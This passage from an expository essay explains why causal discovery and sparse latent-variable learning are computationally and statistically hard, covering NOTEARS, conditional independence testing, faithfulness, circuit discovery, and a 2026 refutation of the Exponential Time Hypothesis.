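Volodin also gives two cases that are easy to solve. If each action affects exactly one variable, actions on the same variable push the observations in the same or opposite directions. On the grid, away from the walls, left and right have opposite effects, and so do up and down. A learner can therefore group left with right and up with down, even after a linear map has scrambled the coordinates, and use the groups to recover the column and the row.

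The other easy case has no actions. If the variables can be complex numbers, the learner can usually just diagonalise A, a standard calculation that makes each variable depend only on itself. For real variables, Volodin suggests a related standard form as an approximation. In the example of two connected rooms, this quickly gives the sum and difference of the temperatures, which is the sparsest description but does not recover the original variables, the temperatures of the two rooms.

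Volodin then argues that the nonlinear problem must be NP-hard because it includes the linear one. This doesn't follow if the encoder can be any function, because a more flexible encoder can give a sparser answer even on a linear system. At the extreme, Volodin's packed code can need as few as three edges and requires no search. The hardness result therefore applies to linear encoders, and showing that a particular class of neural encoders is equally hard would require a separate proof.

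### Fewer trials in reinforcement learning

Sparsity can also reduce how much experience an agent needs. Suppose a state has ten variables, and each variable and the action can take four values. A full table of what happens next needs about 4.2 million rows, one for each combination. If each variable in the next state has at most three parents, ten tables of 64 rows are enough.

*Exploiting Causal Graph Priors with Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2023) uses this when people already know some of the edges, as doctors might know that a drug affects blood pressure. Before each episode, the method randomly picks a graph that contains the known edges and limits how many parents each variable has. Graphs that seem more plausible so far are more likely to be picked. The method then picks transition probabilities for that graph, plans the best behaviour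 for them, acts, and updates its estimates.

Their measure is regret, the total reward lost compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start. Leaving out less important factors, the average regret over K episodes grows at most like

√(K / 2^η)

where η measures how much of the graph is known in advance. Raising η by 2 halves this bound. In simple test environments, the method learned much more efficiently than one without a graph and almost as efficiently as one with the complete graph.

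This saves experience but may not save computing time, because the method has to keep track of the possible parent sets and solve a planning problem in every episode. Known edges reduce the number of parent sets. In the example with 11 inputs and at most three parents, each variable has 232 possible sets, but only 56 once one parent is known and 10 once two are. Mutti and colleagues also start with named variables, so their result shows the value of a sparse graph after someone has found the variables.

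### Limits that faster computers cannot remove

Chickering, Heckerman and Meek gave their learner the exact distribution, so the difficulty they found is purely computational. Real learners also have to infer the distribution from limited data, and more computing power doesn't help with that. The efficient methods above leave this problem out because they assume that tests of independence give exact answers.

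*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2020) proves that no general-purpose test can reliably tell whether X and Y are independent given Z when the variables are continuous. If a test limits false alarms to 5% for every continuous distribution in which X and Y are independent given Z, its chance of detecting a real dependence is also at most 5%, however large the sample.

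As in the packed code, the distant decimal digits of Z could encode X. Z would then determine X, so X and Y would be independent given Z. No finite set of data can rule this out, so useful tests of conditional independence have to assume something about the distributions, for example that relationships are smooth or linear.

Faithfulness causes another problem. Exact cancellations between effects are unlikely, but near-cancellations can be just as damaging in a limited sample. Suppose A, B and C each have variance 1 and follow

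B = 0.5 A + noise
C = 0.30 A − 0.58 B + noise

The direct effect of A on C is 0.30 and the indirect effect through B is −0.29, so their correlation is only 0.01. A standard test at the 5% level needs about 78,000 samples to have an 80% chance of detecting this correlation. With 10,000 samples, the chance is about 17%. When the test misses the correlation, PC deletes the edge from A to C. It then orients the remaining edges so that A and C both cause B, which reverses the true arrow from B to C. The resulting graph has two edges, one fewer than the true graph.

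In *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, Uhler and colleagues (2013) studied how common near-cancellations are. Exact violations of faithfulness have zero volume in the space of possible effect sizes, but near-violations can fill a surprisingly large part of it. This limits PC even when the relationships are linear and the noise is Gaussian. Ni likewise notes that strong guarantees often require the relevant associations to be at least some minimum distance from zero. With limited data, PC's output can also depend on the order in which the variables are listed.

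Searching directly for the sparsest compatible graph can work under weaker assumptions than faithfulness, as Ni also reports. One way is to consider every causal order, but 10 variables have 3.6 million orders and 20 have about 2 × 10¹⁸. The search also doesn't handle every cancellation. If the effects of A on C cancelled exactly, the wrong two-edge graph would fit perfectly and be sparser than the true one.

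### Replacing the search with gradients

Many recent methods avoid trying graphs one at a time. NOTEARS, which Zheng, Aragam and colleagues introduced in *DAGs with NO TEARS* (2018), gives every possible edge a numerical weight and adjusts all the weights together. Its main innovation is a smooth function that equals zero exactly when the weights contain no cycle:

h(W) = tr(exp(W ∘ W)) − d

Here W is the matrix of weights, W ∘ W squares each entry, d is the number of variables, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The exponential adds up routes of every length through the graph, and its diagonal contains the totals for routes that return to their starting point. For two variables with weight p in one direction and q in the other, h = 2 cosh(pq) − 2, which is zero only if p or q is zero.

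This turns a search over graphs into gradient-based optimisation, but it doesn't remove the hardness. The optimiser can still stop at a local optimum, as it sometimes did when CauseOccam relaxed its edge masks.

Another criticism is that such methods can rely on the scale of the variables. Suppose X has variance 1 and Y equals X plus independent noise of variance 1, with everything Gaussian. Both causal directions fit the distribution equally well, but NOTEARS favors the one with the smaller sum of mean squared prediction errors. In the correct direction, from X to Y, the errors are 1 for X and 1 for Y, which sum to 2. In the wrong direction they are 2 for Y and 0.5 for X, which sum to 2.5, so NOTEARS favors the correct direction. Now suppose someone records Y in units ten times as large. The sums become 1.01 for the correct direction and 0.52 for the wrong one, so NOTEARS favors the wrong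 direction even though the system is the same.

*Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) found that variance tends to increase along the causal order in common simulated benchmarks. Sorting variables by variance performed well on these benchmarks, and methods like NOTEARS did much worse once the variables were rescaled to have equal variance. Scale can be evidence of causal order in some cases. For example, Ni describes a theorem that the whole graph is identifiable if all the noise terms have equal variance. But this is a poor assumption for variables that come from an encoder, because most identifiability theorems recover them only up to rescaling, so their variances depend partly on the encoder.

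### Models that have already learned to find graphs

A pretrained model does most of its computation before it receives the data set of interest. The model in *CDFM* is trained on artificial examples, and can then output a graph for a new table of measurements without running a separate search. It standardises the columns first, so differences in variance cannot serve as a simple clue to the graph.

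This approach still needs assumptions. The CDFM paper restates a theorem that any joint distribution of two variables fits a causal model in either direction. The noise variable in such a model can be constructed in the same way as the percentile in the height and weight example. The model can therefore infer a direction only if it treats some mechanisms as more likely than others, which it learns to do from its training data. The guarantee for CDFM requires that no wrong graph can produce the same data distribution as the true one using any mechanism in the training family. It also assumes that training reaches the best possible solution and that the new data set is very large.

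Pretraining does not overturn the hardness results either. It can reduce the computation needed to find good answers for data that resemble the training examples, which may be all a user needs, without solving every possible instance.

### Searching for circuits

The search for an explanation inside a trained network has similar limits. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed many versions of this search in standard multi-layer networks. Many, such as finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour, are intractable in the worst case. Several remain intractable when the network or circuit is restricted in natural ways, or when an approximate answer is enough.

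Some more modest problems are tractable, such as finding a circuit that works and has at least one part whose removal would break it. The full network performs the task and an empty one doesn't, so if researchers switch parts off in a fixed order, the behaviour must break at some step. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a step among 1,000 parts in about ten tests. The circuit left just before that step may still contain many useless parts.

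This means that the published circuits for the weight-sparse language models, though small, may not be the smallest possible. Researchers can still test directly whether a circuit is enough for a task, so this matters mainly if they want to conclude that no simpler explanation exists.

### What the refutation of October 2026 changed

Some results in complexity theory depended on a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. According to the hypothesis, every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for n variables and some fixed c above zero. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted it with an algorithm whose running time is, apart from a polynomial factor,

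2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. An internal Claude model also found a refutation, which Anthropic published with a formal proof in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

NP-hardness results don't depend on this hypothesis. The new algorithm takes far more than polynomial time, so Chickering's theorems, Volodin's linear result and the limits on approximating matrix sparsification still hold. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow lists P versus NP among the unsolved problems.

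Lower bounds that did rely on the hypothesis have lost their support. Fortnow's earlier post on the same blog, *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives the example of finding k people who all know one another in a group of n. The hypothesis implied that no method could do much better than trying every set of k people. Any similar argument that a search for k parents must take that long now needs another basis, though Fortnow points out that the bounds may still be true.

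The refutation doesn't automatically speed up structure learning either. To use OpenAI's new algorithm, one has to translate a problem into 3-SAT, which may require many extra variables. If a problem of size n becomes a formula with n² variables, the algorithm takes longer than trying 2ⁿ possibilities directly. Fortnow gives the travelling salesman problem as a case where the translation adds too many variables for the algorithm to help. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even for 3-SAT, the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

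### Sparse graphs that are not the sparsest

Causal discovery can still succeed in many cases even though it is hard in the worst case. The hard instances come from street maps and matrices chosen for proofs, and causal discovery in a game or a kitchen may be much easier. By 2013, according to Claassen and colleagues, exact methods could find the best Bayesian network for 30 to 60 variables if the graph was sparse enough. CauseOccam found graphs with few edges in several games despite Volodin's hardness result.

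But a learner may also stop at a graph that is sparse without being the sparsest. Suppose the encoder in the grid starts with the diagonal coordinates and slowly turns its axes towards column and row. At every angle in between, both variables still depend on both coordinates and all four buttons, so the graph keeps its twelve edges. The count drops to six only when the axes line up exactly, so until then it doesn't show whether the encoder is turning the right way. Relaxed penalties help because they can remove an edge once its effect is weak enough, but this may happen only near the right answer.

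The theorems don't cover a learner that stops early. Lachapelle and colleagues guarantee that the learned variables are correct only if the model fits perfectly and has no more edges than the true graph. With even one extra edge, the guarantee no longer applies, though the variables may still be correct. In an unfamiliar environment, nobody knows the true number of edges. Finding a sparser graph that fits equally well would prove that the learner stopped too soon, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that it didn't. Repeating the training from different starting points and keeping the sparsest result is sensible, but it doesn't restore the guarantee.

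People face the same computational limits, yet they learn useful concepts such as objects and places. One explanation is that everyday environments are easy instances of the problem, which would make it easier for artificial learners too. Another is that people settle for concepts that are good enough and easy to find. In that case, a learner that found the sparsest graph might discover variables that people never have.
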